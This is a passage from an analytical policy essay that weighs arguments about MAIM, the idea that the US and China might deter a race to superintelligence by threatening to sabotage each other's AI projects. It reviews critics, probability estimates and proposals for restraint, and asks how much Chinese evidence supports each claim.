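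Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to Arnold and other critics in AI Frontiers. They say that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM does not create it. They propose watching for a large fleet of AI systems designing its successors without human help. Most projections, they say, put superintelligence months or years after that point, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. They also think deterrence can work without an exact line, since American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid.

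The power grid is a weaker precedent than it seems, because an attacker knows when it has blacked out a city. When a laboratory automates its research a little more each month, both the laboratory and a foreign agency may fail to notice when it has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that this uncertainty would exist without MAIM, but a declared readiness to sabotage gives each side another reason to conceal its work, which can lower p and so weaken the threat.

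Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare the time a rival needs to detect and stop a project with the "breakout time", the time a state would need to go secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. Sabotage can keep the peace only if detection and response take less time than breakout. They suggest that governments could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, much as navies scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Laboratories would also need security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let a rival government monitor and sabotage them.

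*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the murky period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that a faster but more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks haste leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. A threat of sabotage could easily speed up the race without making it more open.

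### Whether sabotage would work

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a data centre or move a training run to another one, and might eventually spread the work across many sites or put it underground. A saboteur may therefore have to succeed repeatedly, whereas nuclear retaliation needs to succeed only once. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each attack reveals a method that the victim can then block.

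Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. That would matter if the aim were to destroy a national AI industry, but delaying the most advanced training run would involve far fewer targets.

Large data centres are easy to damage. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that Iran hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March and later threatened the $30 billion Stargate data centre in the United Arab Emirates, though it had not attacked it. The attacks support a high q for bombing, at least against sites without strong air defences, but they offer little evidence about whether a covert cyberattack would spoil a training run.

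Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would take so much time and money that the state would fall behind, and that a state that hardened its project while refusing to negotiate would reveal hostile intentions. In the illustrative model, hardening raises the average result of racing to 4.6, against 2 for restraint, so the burden of hardening would have to lower that result by more than 2.6 to remove the advantage. That is about a quarter of the value of winning, and if winning brings anything like world dominance, construction would cost far less than that. Delay is a more plausible deterrent, because a state that spends a year digging tunnels may lose the race.

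The second reply is stronger. If hardening convinced the rival that it must act, so that p and c both rose to 1, the chance of sabotage would be 0.5. Racing would still be worthwhile, but only just, and a cost slightly above 0.5 would change that. But states harden valuable buildings for many reasons. China's rules on critical infrastructure are older than MAIM, and it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence of a secret bid for dominance.

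Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM could be useful without stopping superintelligence. It might steer a rival away from the riskiest methods, or delay the project by some years, leaving time to agree on inspections. They liken it to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) judged in November that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make Tehran negotiate the programme away had not yet succeeded. China would be a much harder case because, unlike Iran, it has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A supporter could answer, though, that Hendrycks and Khoja promise only delay.

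Israel's bombing of Osirak in 1981 forced Iraq onto a slower technical route to a bomb, but it also led Iraq to set up a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before. Sabotage of an AI project could plausibly have the same two effects, delaying the victim by some months while persuading its leaders that they needed superintelligence after all. In the model, the attack would raise V for the next attempt and lower p and q.

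The threat is therefore most likely to slow a race early on, while the largest projects are conspicuous and poorly protected. It would weaken as governments prepared, unless they agreed to stay vulnerable. A supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts this and argues that states should make such an agreement. The commenter also suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage a rival that started building a large underground data centre, but that would give the rival a reason to start digging before anyone made the threat.

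### Whether the rival would carry it out

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, gives the most explicit estimates in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He reverses the usual roles, so that the United States is racing and China must decide whether to sabotage it. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70%. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

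The first two figures give a 42% chance of serious Chinese sabotage, which in the illustrative model is too low to deter Washington from racing. The estimate fits the model only loosely, because a six-month delay is less severe than the loss of a project, and Delaney's percentages are personal judgements. Still, Delaney takes the argument for MAIM seriously and thinks it more likely than not that serious sabotage would not happen.

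Delaney gives reasons on both sides. Even a superintelligence might fail to disable every Chinese nuclear missile, so China might not expect to lose its independence. Chinese leaders might also expect to catch up, perhaps by stealing American models, and they would fear a war. On the other hand, they would have little reason to trust American promises once the United States had overwhelming power. One remedy Delaney suggests is that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts it would accept such a strict limit.

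James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argues that AGI would give no country a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could rehearse the attack. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong had reached a similar view of earlier AI. Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe, so one who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still order an attack.

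The saboteur also has to worry about the victim's response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China hacked an American laboratory, it could not be sure how Washington would classify the attack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could exploit this uncertainty by promising massive retaliation, hardening its projects and keeping rivals uncertain about its progress, though they admit this would be risky.

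Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM depends neither on retaliation nor on knowing who carried out an attack. That is true of deterrence by denial, but it does not address Wildeford and Delaney's objection that fear of the victim's retaliation could stop the saboteur from acting at all. The supporter who replied to them concedes this, calls a threat of all-out retaliation "effective hardening", and considers it plausible, though destabilising.

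Hendrycks and Khoja's stronger argument is that frightened governments would consider sabotage even without MAIM, and that an agreed ladder of escalation would be safer than improvisation. That is a good reason to discuss the danger in advance. It may also be a reason to build up the means of sabotage, but only if the other side sees preparation as a warning rather than the start of an attack. China's complaint about the National Time Service Center suggests that it would see preparation as the start of an attack.

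### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr has since argued, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could dominate the rest or when a preventive strike would be worth the risk. He is more worried about a series of smaller disasters, such as a terrorist using AI to make a pathogen.

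He calls his proposal "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. The centrepiece is making American society harder to disrupt, which includes protecting the power grid and other essential services, as well as hardening, dispersing and concealing AI facilities.

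In the illustrative model, these same steps make racing the better choice. Suppose hardening cuts q to 0.5, concealment cuts p to 0.4 and the promise not to attack cuts c to 0.2. The chance of sabotage falls to 4%, and racing yields 9.4, compared with 2 for restraint. Mazarr's proposal can prevent a race only if he is right that finishing first brings no great advantage. If he is wrong, it would protect both competitors' projects until one of them finished. Concealment also undermines his call for better intelligence, because American agencies would find Chinese projects harder to track if China concealed them too.

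A related proposal, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), focuses on how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their existence even if it had very powerful AI. The paper does not claim that this is the best available policy, but it suggests that even a modest increase in a rival's confidence in US restraint might be enough to keep that rival from starting a preventive war.

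Chinese scholars ask for some of the same reassurance measures. Cai Cuihong asks for accident reports, and Qi Haotian asks for a hotline. Like Mazarr, Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao combine such measures with advice to strengthen their own side.

The proposals differ most in what they would put off limits. Mazarr's pledge would cover AI projects in general, whereas Ding and Jiang ask only for nuclear systems to be protected. Chinese scholars also want relief from American export controls, which Mazarr does not offer. If Washington promised not to bomb Chinese data centres but kept trying to deny them chips, many in Beijing would consider the promise a small concession.

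There is more common ground on accidents. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. His subject is current military uses of AI, not AGI. He also argues that a nuclear power that is confident it can retaliate has less reason to take risks with AI, which would give the United States an interest in the survival of China's missiles too.

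In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts jointly warned that an AI system that interfered with nuclear command could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They proposed putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control and setting up a hotline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. These measures would not forbid a person from ordering the sabotage of a commercial laboratory.

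### Which claims about China have Chinese evidence behind them

The claim best supported by Chinese sources is that Beijing does not organise its AI policy around a single breakthrough. Mazarr cites "most reports" on Chinese official perceptions for this view but does not name them, and CNAS reaches a similar but more tentative conclusion. Chinese policy documents and the work of Lu Chuanying and Di Dongsheng also support it. But the *Qiushi* essay on an intelligence explosion, published after Mazarr wrote, suggests that some people in the Party now take the possibility of a sudden leap in AI more seriously.

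By contrast, Hendrycks and Khoja say "we should assume" Chinese analysts are as alert to superintelligence as American ones. Delaney likewise treats China as a competent observer of American laboratories. This may be true of China's intelligence services, whose views outsiders cannot read, but Chinese writers have published so little about MAIM that there is little public evidence for it. Delaney himself says supporters of MAIM should raise China's awareness of the danger, which would hardly be necessary if Chinese leaders already understood it.

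His 70% estimate that China would expect to lose nearly all its power is also a Western guess. Chinese scholars do fear that American military AI could threaten China's nuclear forces, but that fear is narrower and concerns weapons and surveillance. Delaney remarks that influential Chinese people are more sceptical of large language models than Americans are. That claim has better support, since Di and the advocates of embodied AI say much the same.

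Arnold assumes that China would conceal its progress and might spread false information to look less advanced, but he cites no Chinese plan to do so. He acknowledges that China's open models count against this assumption, though the reported limits on researchers' travel fit it better. It is reasonable to infer such deception from the threat of sabotage, since any government would have a motive to mislead a rival making that threat, but no one has observed it in China.

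Hu's essay, rather than any official statement, is the clearest Chinese evidence that China would retaliate after a strike. Even without it, Americans have good general reasons to expect a nuclear power to retaliate if they bombed its territory.

The evidence is weakest on whether China would carry out sabotage itself, although MAIM is supposed to be mutual. Delaney's 60% figure is not based on any Chinese source. Even if the American accusations about Volt Typhoon are true, they are better evidence that China could commit sabotage than that it would sabotage an AI laboratory in peacetime. None of the Chinese scholars or officials discussed here proposes sabotaging an American project to keep it from succeeding.
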